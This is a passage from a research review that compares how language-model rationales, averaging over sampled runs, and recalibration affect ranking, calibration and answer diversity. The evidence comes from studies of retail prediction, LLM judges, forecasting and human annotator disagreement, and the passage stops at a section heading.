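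| Trained without rationales | 62.4 | 31.0 | 11.4% |
| Trained and tested with rationales | 57.4 | 27.8 | Almost none |
| Trained with rationales, tested without | 58.8 | 30.8 | 21.4% |
| Average over eight rationales | 59.2 | 30.7 | 20% |

In one case, the query was how to help a jammed finger, and the passage mainly compared jammed fingers with broken ones. The rationale described the passage as "somewhat relevant", treated that as sufficient, and ended by stating that the answer was true. The model then gave a probability of 99.9%, while the version trained without rationales gave 37.4%. A passage entirely about treating jammed fingers could hardly score higher, so the model had lost the distinction between partly and fully relevant passages that it needed for ranking.

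The same rationales often helped with simple yes-or-no decisions. In four of the five parts of MS MARCO, the rationale-trained model classified passages better with its rationale than without it, on a score that combines missed passages and false alarms. On average, however, it ranked passages worse with the rationale. The rationale's effect also depended on model size. Switching it off lowered the smallest model's result on BRIGHT from 15.6 to 11.6; that model has 1.5 billion parameters.

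Averaging over different rationales for the same passage brought back intermediate probabilities because the rationales reached different conclusions. It raised the ranking score by 1.8 points on MS MARCO and 2.9 on BRIGHT, but the version trained without rationales still scored higher on both.

In the retail study, averaging the predictions from three sampled rationales recovered only 28% of the AUC gap. For squared error, averaging three independent samples would remove two-thirds of the variance between rationales. AUC does not follow that formula exactly, so we cannot use the 28% to divide the gap into noise and bias. But if the loss came only from random differences between rationales, the recovery would probably be larger. Most of the loss may come from errors the rationales share, such as leaving out the same predictor.

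### Better calibration with a worse ranking

A model can rank customers well and still give probabilities that are far too high. This happened with the multi-task version on grocery coupons, where 19.9% of customers redeemed the offer:

| Readout | AUC | Brier score | Mean predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | .697 | .469 | 75.9% |
| Rationale first | .682 | .219 | 21.3% |
| Stated probability | .689 | .149 | 22.2% |

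The direct readout had the best AUC and by far the worst Brier score. A shop could use it to choose which 500 customers get a coupon, but its forecast of total redemptions would be almost four times too high. The rationale corrected the average prediction but lowered AUC by 1.5 points.

Forecasting 19.9% for every customer, without distinguishing between them, would give a Brier score of .199 × .801, or about .159. The rationale-first readout scored worse than this and the stated probability slightly better, so the improvement in the Brier score is less impressive than it looks. A shop with records of past offers could also correct the average without rationales, by rescaling the direct probabilities to match those records. Rescaling leaves the AUC unchanged as long as it preserves the order of the predictions.

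Asking the model to state a probability did not always improve on the direct readout. The in-domain version already had a good Brier score of .104 with the direct readout, and doing so lowered its AUC by 4.6 points. The trained models also failed on a quantity they had not seen in training, the share of customers a shop would lose by removing a product, and gave almost the same number for every product. GPT-5.5 ranked the products well, with a correlation of .894, but its estimates were 17 percentage points too high.

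The best language-model predictions missed some of the information in the data. Gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, ranked outcomes better wherever the team could fit them. On product removals, the trees had an AUC of .838, compared with .766 for the best language-model readout. On vouchers, they reached .866 with the full set of features.

Kraisingkorn and colleagues still see a use for rationales, because analysts can read and question them. They recommend taking the prediction from the direct readout and having the model explain it afterwards. This protects the ranking, but because the explanation plays no part in producing the prediction, an analyst would be mistaken to read it as the model's reasons for choosing a customer.

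### Sharper scores from language-model judges

Wang, Zhang and Choi made a similar comparison for LLM judges, which scored other models' answers from 1 to 9 either immediately or after writing a brief explanation. The researchers recorded the probability of each score and checked whether the answer people preferred scored higher. They used 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench.

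The explanations narrowed the distribution of scores, an effect called sharpening. When GPT-4o scored single answers on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of the scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was .103 without an explanation and .039 with one. On the original scale, it fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from .101 to .060 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Sharpening matters most to a user who takes the mean of the distribution. These are the percentages of RewardBench pairs that each judge ordered correctly when it scored the answers separately:

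| Judge | Mode, with explanation | Mode, without | Mean, with explanation | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Omitting the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when each answer's score was the mean of the model's score distribution, but by only 1.4 points when it was the mode. The mode often gives both answers the same score. Without explanations, GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean was higher for the better answer in 72% of those ties.

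The researchers also had judges score two answers in the same prompt. Across four judges, both ways of scoring and five sets of answers, omitting the explanation gave better results in 30 of the 40 comparisons that used the mean. Like the retail cells, these comparisons share models and questions, so they are not 40 independent results.

Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute the harm to sharpening, at least for the smaller models, but the amount of sharpening does not seem to predict the amount of harm. GPT-4o's distribution narrowed more than Llama's, yet its accuracy fell by 0.6 points, compared with 6.6 for Llama. The narrower distributions also kept some information about human disagreement. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the spread of GPT-4o's scores and the spread of human preferences was .21 with an explanation and .24 without one. For Llama, the correlation was higher with an explanation.

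Another reason for caution about the standard deviations is that each judge wrote only one explanation per prompt, using greedy decoding. Neither the main results nor the appendix includes sampled explanations. The .039 therefore reflects only the variance within a single rationale, and another explanation might have led to a narrow distribution around a different score.

We can calculate how much the explanations would have to differ to make up for the lost spread. Variances add, so for an answer with the average standard deviations, the missing part is

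$$\sqrt{0.103^2 - 0.039^2} \approx 0.095$$

This is about three-quarters of a point on the 1-to-9 scale. If the mean scores after different explanations varied by that much, the distribution across all explanations would be as wide as the direct readout's, and averaging over many explanations could recover the spread. If they varied by much less, the judge would have become more certain overall. The same question applies to the extreme probabilities in the retail study, which also followed a single rationale for each customer.

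### Judges that compare two answers

Explanations helped more when a judge had to choose between two answers without scoring them. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench, using the mean, was 74.2% with an explanation and 68.6% without one. Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4% when it had to choose immediately. That is worse than guessing, so the change of format may have disrupted the judge as well as removing its reasoning. GPT-4o was more accurate without an explanation on RewardBench (90.5% against 88.6%) but less accurate without one on MT-Bench.

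Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two answers is harder for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning can outweigh the information lost to sharpening. This agrees with Lanham and colleagues' finding that smaller models changed their answers more often when they wrote a rationale.

Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, reversing the order changed the preference by almost the same amount on average with and without an explanation (.086 and .087 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the average squared change was .083 with an explanation and only .037 without one. Squaring shrinks small changes but leaves a change of 1 as it is, so nearly all the changes with an explanation must have been complete reversals, while more of those without one were small shifts in probability.

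Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 more recent judges on 650 questions. For each question, a judge compared every pair among six answers in both orders. Feng and colleagues first asked for an explanation before each verdict, then repeated the test asking for only the verdict. They counted how often the verdicts from the two orders were inconsistent.

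Removing the explanations made 10 of the 13 judges less consistent when the answers came from six models of different ability. For Llama-3.1-8B, inconsistent verdicts rose from 22.1% to 36.4% of pairs. When all six answers came from the same model and were harder to tell apart, seven judges became less consistent and six became more so:

| Judge, on the harder pairs | Inconsistent with explanation | Inconsistent without |
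|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 34.9% |

Exceptions in the results cast doubt on Feng and colleagues' conclusion that weaker judges need explanations for difficult comparisons while some of the strongest do not. GPT-4o-mini was among the least consistent judges with explanations but improved without them, and the small Qwen3-4B barely changed. Qwen3-235B, one of the more consistent judges, became slightly worse without them.

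A judge can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by declaring every pair a tie. Across the 13 judges, those with more inconsistent verdicts made more errors on questions with known answers, but this does not show that removing explanations changed any one judge's accuracy. Some of the judges, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, are also reasoning models, so they may have written a rationale before their visible answer even when told to give only a verdict.

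## Measurements of what averaging several rationales gains

The squared error of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average squared error of the individual predictions, but the gain may be small. Forecasting is a good place to measure this gain because each prediction is a probability and the event later either happens or does not.

Averaging *K* independent runs divides the variance between runs, *V*, by *K*. It doesn't change the bias the runs share or the randomness of the event. So the Brier score for one run exceeds the score for an average of *K* runs by *V*(1 − 1/*K*). We can use this to estimate *V* from two published scores and work out how much averaging more runs could lower the score.

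### Ten runs of one forecasting system

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model each search the news, reason about what they find and state a probability. The system then combines these forecasts and applies a statistical correction.

The team collected 50 forecasts for each of 1,610 prediction-market questions and averaged samples of different sizes. The Brier score fell sharply as the sample size rose from one forecast to five, and a little more by fifteen, as we would expect from independent runs.

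On a set of questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, a single run scored 0.1182. Combining ten runs gave nearly the same score whether the forecasts were combined by the mean (0.1140), the median (0.1138), or a mean that left out the highest and lowest forecasts (0.1142).

The first two scores give a *V* of about 0.0047, so a forecast typically moved by about 7 percentage points between runs. Averaging an unlimited number of runs would score about 0.1135, hardly better than averaging ten. These estimates are rough because the single-run score depends on which run is drawn for each question. Alur and colleagues report a single-run score of 0.1199 in another comparison on the same questions, which would raise the gain from averaging ten runs from 0.0042 to 0.0059.

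The team calls averaging "absolutely essential" for the best performance. A gain of 4% or 5% can matter when leading systems score almost the same, but averaging never removed more than 6% of a single run's error, however many runs the team used.

We also can't attribute the variation to the rationales alone. Each run chose its own searches, so two runs could disagree because they had read different articles. Search greatly improved this system's forecasts on 64 live markets, where its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it.

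### Averaging compared with recalibration

Someone with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can correct part of the shared bias. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the record and replaces each new forecast with the corresponding value on the curve. Isotonic regression does the same with a series of rising steps. Neither method needs extra runs of the model.

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, compared these corrections with averaging on 1,614 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. They fitted Platt scaling on 1,917 earlier questions. The table gives their Brier scores, with an estimate in the fourth column of what an unlimited number of samples would achieve:

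| Model | One forecast | Average (samples) | Unlimited samples, estimated | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.143 (3) | 0.142 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.157 | 0.151 (10) | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.143 (10) | 0.141 | 0.142 | 0.137 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.169 (10) | 0.167 | 0.151 | 0.141 |

For Claude and Llama, recalibration improved predictions at least three times as much as averaging did, and averaging more samples would not have made up the difference. Most of their removable error was therefore bias. Qwen3-32B's predictions varied much more between samples, so averaging helped almost as much as Platt scaling.

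The single forecast came from greedy decoding, but the estimates assume it was a random draw like the others. Part of each difference may therefore be due to the change from greedy decoding to sampling.

Averaging raised the AUC of all four models, with the largest gain for Qwen3-32B, from 0.661 to 0.700. Platt scaling could not raise AUC because it leaves the ranking of predictions unchanged. The Bridgewater system combines the two methods.

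There, the correction multiplied each forecast's log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), by √3, which changes a forecast of 70% to 81%. The correction lowered the score of the ten-run average from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger improvement than averaging had produced. Alur and colleagues argue that language models hedge too much, probably because of their training on human feedback. But averaging may have caused some of the hedging, because the average of well-calibrated forecasts is underconfident when the forecasts disagree. The team does not report the correction's effect on single runs, which would separate the two causes.

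Dai and colleagues found the opposite, that stated probabilities were too extreme. A correction that suits one system could therefore harm another, and even a fitted correction may fail on new questions. When they applied their fitted correction, Platt scaling, to questions from another market, Kalshi, Qwen3-32B's Brier score worsened from 0.238 to 0.251. One possible reason is that the fitted curve also reflects how often events happened in the data used to fit it.

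### Five samples as a control

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, built a system that arranges past events in a network of causes before forecasting. It calls the language model about five times per question, so they tested whether five ordinary forecasts would do as well. In the control, DeepSeek-V3 listed the possible outcomes, gave each a probability and added up those that counted as "yes". They used 128 questions from each of eight collections:

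| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.2347 | 15.2% | 550 |
| Average of five forecasts | 0.2307 | 14.9% | 2,751 |
| CHAIN | 0.1989 | 8.1% | 13,371 |

Averaging barely reduced calibration error, the typical gap between the predicted probability and how often such events happened. The estimated variance is 0.0050, close to the values for the Bridgewater system and Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging unlimited rationales would still give a Brier score of about 0.230, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

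The control does not show that CHAIN reasons better, because CHAIN used almost five times as many tokens as the five forecasts and had a collection of documents that the control did not. The temperature was also only 0.3, and the forecasts would probably vary more at a higher temperature. That would make the gain from averaging look larger without necessarily improving the final average.

Recalibration gave mixed results in the same study. Across three models and the eight collections, Platt scaling worsened the average Brier score from 0.253 to 0.267, while temperature scaling improved it to 0.237. Temperature scaling has a single setting and can only move forecasts towards or away from 50%, which may have made it safer with so few questions in each collection.

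### Combining numbers or reading the rationales

An average uses only the final numbers. If the rationales contained useful information that isn't in the numbers, a model given all of them might predict more accurately than the average.

Alur and colleagues gave ten runs to a supervising model. When it had to choose the best forecast, it scored 0.1191 (lower is better), hardly better than the 0.1199 for a random run. When it could reason its way to a new forecast, it scored 0.1168, worse than the 0.1140 from simply averaging the ten forecasts. The team read the supervising model's reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to unusual opinions.

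The supervisor beat the mean, with a score of 0.1125, only when it could run new searches to settle disagreements and the system ignored any revision in which the supervisor was not highly confident. The rationales helped identify what to check, but the improvement also depended on new evidence.

Dai and colleagues found something similar with a one-billion-parameter model that they trained to correct forecasts. The model normally saw the question and the stated probability. Adding the rationale barely changed the Brier score, which went from 0.126 to 0.125 for Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts and from 0.136 to 0.137 for Llama's. Either the rationales held little extra information about the outcome, or a model this small could not extract it.

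### Steady forecasts and forecasts that jump

In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models for the probability that a late-stage cancer trial would run to completion. The main test covered 675 trials, and each model forecast 150 of them six times. The median standard deviation between runs was only 1.8 to 2.2 percentage points across the four models.

A standard deviation of 2 percentage points is a variance of 0.0004, so averaging could improve the Brier score on such a trial by at most 0.0004. By comparison, Platt scaling improved Claude Opus 5.5's Brier score on the full set from 0.101 to 0.091. A few unstable trials could make the average variance larger than the median, but on most trials averaging could improve the score very little.

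Memorization may explain some of this steadiness. Given only a trial's design, Claude returned the trial's exact registry number in 69% of cases. A model that has memorized a trial's outcome would probably change its forecast little between runs, so forecasts of new events might vary more.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by contrast, answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the 675 trials, and its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the 0.185 that a constant forecast would get. Over the six runs, its forecast stayed the same for 43% of trials and jumped between 0 and 100 for 21%. The median standard deviation does not reflect these jumps because they affected a minority of trials.

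If the model answered only 0 or 100 on the trials that jumped, the variance over each trial's six runs was between 0.139, when one run disagreed with the others, and 0.25, when the runs split evenly. Averaging the six runs would then improve the overall Brier score by 0.029 to 0.053. This gain is large compared with those in the other studies, but smaller than the 0.075 that Platt scaling achieved on the full set.

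Averaging would not improve forecasts that were the same in every run. If the model gave a trial no chance of being completed in all six runs and the trial was completed, the average would still be 0 and its Brier score 1. Platt scaling can raise such a forecast because it uses past data on how often events with a forecast of 0 happened anyway.

The choice between mean and median would also matter here, unlike in the Bridgewater system. With only two possible answers, the median is a majority vote. Suppose five runs give 100, 100, 100, 0 and 0, and the trial's true chance of completion is 60%. The mean is 60%, with an expected Brier score of 0.24, while the median is 100%, with an expected score of 0.40.

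Fezzi's prompt asked for a single answer line, so these forecasts had no visible rationale. DeepSeek did reason separately before answering, and its output averaged about 4,600 tokens per call. Its extreme answers resemble the sharpening that other models showed after a rationale, but testing whether the reasoning caused them would require running DeepSeek with its reasoning switched off.

### Voting on questions of fact

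Sampling can help even when a rationale has little apparent work to do. Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026), in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, divided the subjects in MMLU into those that mainly require calculation or formal reasoning and those that mainly require recall. For GPT-4o, one rationale raised accuracy on the first group from 75.45% to 90.38%. These are the results for recall:

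| Model | Direct answer | One rationale | Vote over 5 | Vote over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.56% | 87.12% | 87.85% | 88.04% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.18% | 80.56% | 81.71% | 81.74% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.65% | 79.29% | 79.81% | 81.65% |

The vote over 20 rationales was more accurate than a single rationale for all three models. For Qwen, writing one rationale lowered accuracy, but the vote raised it above the level reached with no rationale.

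Hoshino and colleagues attribute the gain to the vote filtering out incorrect reasoning. The share of samples that agreed with the winning answer did correlate moderately with correctness, at about 0.4. But the vote counts only answers, so the gain would look the same if the rationales had no effect and the answers varied by chance.

In one example, the model was asked at which stage of planning a situation analysis takes place. It gave different answers in two samples, each time explaining why the analysis belonged to the stage it chose. The rationales may have led to the answers, or the model may have already leaned towards a different option in each sample and then justified it. A vote over the answers cannot distinguish these cases.

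Qwen's results also fit the possibility that rationales add noise that the vote then removes. That would not explain all of its improvement, because the vote over 20 was a point more accurate than the direct answer. However, the direct answers were sampled too, so they also contained some noise. Taking the most probable option each time might have raised the direct score. For a multiple-choice question, this gives the result of an unlimited vote over direct answers with only one call, but the study did not include it.

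### Whether more samples make reasoning more faithful

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, gave four models 100 problems from GSM8K and sampled 1, 5 or 20 rationales for each. The measure of faithfulness compared each sampled answer with an answer the model gave without reasoning. If the two differed, the rationale counted as faithful:

| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples | "Faithful" share with 1, 5 and 20 samples |
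|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 54%, 51%, 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 27%, 89%, 66% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 44%, 48%, 54% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 26%, 21%, 22% |

This measure is weak evidence of whether a rationale describes what produced the answer. A rationale can describe the calculation accurately and still count as unfaithful if the model could also have answered directly. One with an arithmetic slip counts as faithful if the slip changes the answer. DeepSeek was right 98% of the time with one rationale, so its 44% is mostly the share of problems it got wrong without one. Mehta acknowledges that the test measures whether reasoning was necessary, not whether it caused the answer.

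The rise from 27% to 89% for Claude is also hard to explain as an effect of sample count. Each rationale came from a separate call with the same prompt and temperature, and the model had no information about how many others there would be. Each should therefore have been equally likely to differ from the direct answer, whether it was the only sample or one of twenty. Because the calls were separate, Claude also had no opportunity to second-guess itself while producing several rationales, which is the explanation Mehta suggests.

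A problem with data collection or with reading the answers seems more likely. Accuracy on 100 complete problems must be a whole-number percentage, so the reported 74.3% means some responses may have been missing. The reported uncertainty is also too small. For a share of 27% among 100 single rationales, the usual 95% interval is about 18% to 36%, but the paper gives 23% to 31%.

GPT-5.2's gain in accuracy with five samples is more plausible, although it was the only significant change in accuracy among eight comparisons and fell to 8 points with twenty samples. It is further evidence that voting can improve answers to mathematics problems, but we can't tell from it whether the rationales became more faithful.

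### Missing comparisons with direct readouts

None of the forecasting studies above compares an average over rationales with an average over direct readouts that uses the same amount of compute. Repeating the same prompt adds little to a direct readout, but rewording the question produces different readouts to average. Each readout needs only one token of output, so a researcher could run many rewordings with the compute that a few rationales take.

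Existing comparisons give some reason to run this test. In the retail study, averaging three rationales recovered only 28% of the gap to a single direct readout. Dai and colleagues also measured the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after a rationale, which were often extreme. Llama's token probabilities had a Brier score of 0.265, compared with 0.157 for its stated probability. They did not average the token probabilities over several rationales, though there may have been more variance to remove, and they did not report the same readout without a rationale.

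Researchers would also need to sample several forecasts after each rationale to find out how much of the 7-point variation in a system like Bridgewater's comes from the rationales. They would need to give each run the same articles, so that they did not count differences in search results as differences in reasoning.

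## Measurements of diversity: model answers against human answers, and before and after training

An averaged prediction hides disagreement, which matters when a question has no single right answer. If five teachers give the school-day essay a 2 and five give it a 4, the mean is 3, a score that no teacher gave. Researchers call such real differences human label variation. A model that stands in for a group of raters has to match the spread of their answers as well as the average.

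A model's outputs can vary in wording, reasons or final answers, and more variety in one need not mean more in another. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories written by a model before and after further training. On scales where higher means more varied, the variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 but the difference in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the trained model told similar stories in different words. Reasons can also repeat across different cases, as the stock openings in the retail rationales do.

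For a numerical prediction, the diversity that matters is in the final answers. A model can express this diversity by giving different answers in different runs, or by stating in a single answer how people's opinions are divided.

### Stating a proportion or sampling ten answers

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared these two methods on yes-or-no labels from several annotators per item. The labels covered hate speech, three kinds of emotion in online posts, and which of two chatbot replies was more helpful. Each of the five datasets had a random set of 1,000 items and a set of 200 on which annotators strongly disagreed.

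The team tested models of five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. At each size they used an ordinary conversational model, with and without a rationale, and a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 series. They also varied whether the prompt included worked examples and how they obtained the prediction, for 60 set-ups in all.

Two measures compare the model's predictions with people's labels. The first, variance correlation, is the Pearson correlation between the variance of the human labels and the variance implied by the model's prediction. If 60% of annotators call a post hateful, for example, the variance of their labels is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. This correlation shows whether the model can identify the items that divide people. The second measure is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of "yes" labels. The two can give conflicting results, since predicting 80% when the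 true share is 20% gives exactly the right variance but a gap of 0.6.

In 95.0% of 120 comparisons, asking the model to state the share of annotators who would say "yes" gave a better variance correlation than sampling ten answers. It also gave a smaller gap in 92.5% of comparisons on the random items and 98.3% on the disputed ones. Sampling usually predicted the majority label better.

The two methods gave the model different tasks, however. In the sampling condition, it had to give the most likely human label. A model that correctly estimated that 60% of annotators would say "yes" should therefore answer "yes" all ten times, which the researchers would count as a prediction of 100%. The result is a good reason not to estimate annotator disagreement from an ordinary self-consistency vote, but it doesn't show how well sampling would work if the model had to answer each time as one randomly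 chosen annotator.

### Rationales in conversational and reasoning models

Using stated shares, Ni and colleagues compared the models with and without rationales. Writing a rationale brought the conversational models closer to the human share in 72% of 50 comparisons on the random items and 70% on the disputed ones. Reasoning models did better than conversational models in only 18% of comparisons on the disputed items. These are the average gaps on those items when the prompt had no worked examples:

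| Disputed items | Conversational, no rationale | Conversational, with rationale | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

The reasoning models did worse than conversational models with a rationale on all five datasets, but better than conversational models without one on four. The 18% therefore doesn't mean that long reasoning was worse than no reasoning. When the prompt included worked examples, however, the reasoning models had the largest gap on four of the five datasets.

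None of these gaps is small. The team chose disputed items on which between a third and a half of annotators held the minority view, so always answering 50% would leave a gap of at most 0.167, smaller than every average in the table. A model could therefore improve on these items just by hedging more. But hedging can't explain the whole benefit of rationales for conversational models, because rationales also helped on the random items, where people mostly agree and hedging would hurt.

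Rationales improved variance correlation less. On the random items, without worked examples, the conversational models' average correlation rose from 0.143 to 0.177 for chatbot replies, barely changed for hate speech (0.362 to 0.363), and fell slightly for negative emotion.

Ni and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models did badly because of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which rewards a model for reaching a single correct result. They read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its conversational counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the conversational model took into account people from different backgrounds. Longer reasoning rarely produced a significant improvement.

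The cause is less certain than this suggests, because only the largest reasoning model was itself trained by reinforcement learning. The four smaller ones learned by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1. On the random items, the reasoning models also had the smaller gap in 62% of comparisons. This result is marked as statistically significant in the results table, but in the discussion they are described as having no significant advantage on those items.

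### Likelihood ratings from people and from eight models

In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) used a scale from 0 to 100 instead of the yes-or-no labels in the study above. They split 105 items from COPA, an existing test of common-sense reasoning, into 210 pairs of a situation and a possible effect, such as a drought and the crops dying. For each pair, 25 to 30 people rated how likely the effect was. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rated every pair 30 times.

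People's ratings of a given pair nearly always clustered around one value, but they scattered widely when the effect was neither very likely nor very unlikely. Careless rating did not cause this scatter, because when 30 new people rated 30 of the pairs, their mean ratings correlated at 0.98 with the originals and their scatter was similar.

The models' ratings almost always varied less than people's, and Gemini-3's varied less on all 210 pairs. The models also avoided the middle of the scale, so their typical ratings matched people's for very likely and very unlikely effects but not for those in between.

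Kamath and colleagues tried to widen the spread of ratings on 30 of the pairs. They gave each of the 30 runs a different persona, such as a 58-year-old factory worker in Detroit or someone imaginative but prone to worry. The ratings sometimes varied slightly more, but never as much as people's. Raising the temperature also increased the variation, but many outputs turned into endless random text before the spread reached human levels. Pooling all eight models matched the human ratings better than using one model, but not as well as a second group of people did.

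The models' final numbers hardly changed from run to run, yet 90 of the 100 rationales that the researchers read discussed alternative outcomes. For a flat bicycle tyre, one rationale listed pumping it up, replacing the tube, taking it to a shop and doing nothing. The models also tended to write longer rationales for pairs on which people disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.50 for Gemini-3 and between 0.14 and 0.36 for the other models that the researchers could measure.

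The rationale also doesn't seem necessary for the narrow range of answers. At low and medium reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 answered without any apparent reasoning and typically gave the same number in all 30 runs. For the main eight models, changing the effort from low to high never significantly changed the median rating of a pair, though this compares more reasoning with less rather than with none.

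The model was prompted to say how likely the effect was, not to answer as a random member of the public. A model with a stable, accurate estimate should repeat it, so the lack of variation is a failure only if repeated runs are used to represent different people. The missing middle ratings are a problem whether the runs are used to estimate likelihood or to represent different people, and averaging more runs would not supply them.

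### Numbers in the reasoning and numbers in the answer

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity in *UNPREDICTABENCH* by directly asking models for random draws from a known distribution. In one of the 448 tasks, the model has to sample from a Poisson distribution (used for counts of events) with an average of 18. In others, it is given a description of a factory inspection or a short program and has to produce one possible output.

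The researchers gave each task to a model many times in separate calls and compared its answers with 10,000 draws from the true distribution. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A model failed a task if the probability of a gap at least that large between two sets of draws from the same distribution was below 0.0001. With 100 answers per task, the best model, Nemotron-3 Super, passed 32.6% of tasks, while GPT-5.4 passed 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7%.

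They also collected the numbers that appeared in the reasoning of four models and tested them in the same way. These are the pass rates on the text and code tasks with 20 numbers per task:

| Model | Final answers | Numbers in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super | 83.7% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 75.1% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.1% | 47.5% |

Qwen3.5-35B mentioned a range of plausible values while reasoning but repeatedly gave the same one as its final answer. The other three models' final answers were closer to the true distribution than the numbers in their reasoning were, perhaps because the models kept returning to the same few candidates as they reasoned.

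Abaskohi and colleagues also report changes from a run without reasoning, including a gain of 35.18 points for the numbers in Qwen3.5-35B's reasoning and a loss of 33.17 points for those in Nemotron's. Some of these changes imply two different baselines for the same model, so the pass rates are safer to compare. The test also assumes independent draws, but numbers from the same rationale are not independent. With 100 numbers per task, Qwen3.5-35B passed 5.8% of tasks using its reasoning and 3.3% using its final answers, so even the wider set matched the true distribution poorly.

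Reasoning can describe a distribution without helping the model sample from it, as the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) claims. The paper tested prompts as remedies, including one that told the model how lopsided its earlier answers had been and another that told it to pick a number between 0 and 1 and look up the matching option, as a computer program would. But a language model has the same sampling problem when it picks a "random" number.

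### Which stage of training removes the variety

Karouzos and colleagues looked for the source of the narrowing in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. All the versions have 7 billion parameters and start from the same base model, which had only learned to predict text. The Think version learned first by imitating rationales from two other models, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning. The Instruct version started from the model produced by Think's first stage and went through the same kinds of training, but with more varied examples and no rationales. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

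The researchers sampled 16 outputs for each prompt in 15 tasks, removed any rationale, and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Version | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
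| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Most of Think's loss of diversity came from imitation, before any reinforcement learning. The smaller reasoning models that Ni and colleagues tested learned from a single source. If they lost diversity in the same way, imitation may explain their poor results better than rewards for correct answers do. RL-Zero stayed varied, but its versions answered only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think.

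Karouzos and colleagues then switched off Think's rationales by filling in an empty thinking section. The variety of answers did not recover at any stage of training, as it should have if writing a rationale had caused the narrowing. Accuracy did fall, by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on geometry problems. They conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights and not in the format of its output.

The experiment is good evidence that removing a rationale does not restore variety in summaries or stories, but weaker evidence about numerical answers such as scores. The measure of meaning compares sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and "The total is 12" and "the total is 13" have almost the same embedding. A second measure, which checks whether one answer contradicts another, rose on GSM8K from 0.70 to 0.87 when the rationale was removed. Together with the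 loss of accuracy, this suggests that the final numbers varied more without a rationale, mostly because more of them were wrong.

### Why rewards for correct answers concentrate probability

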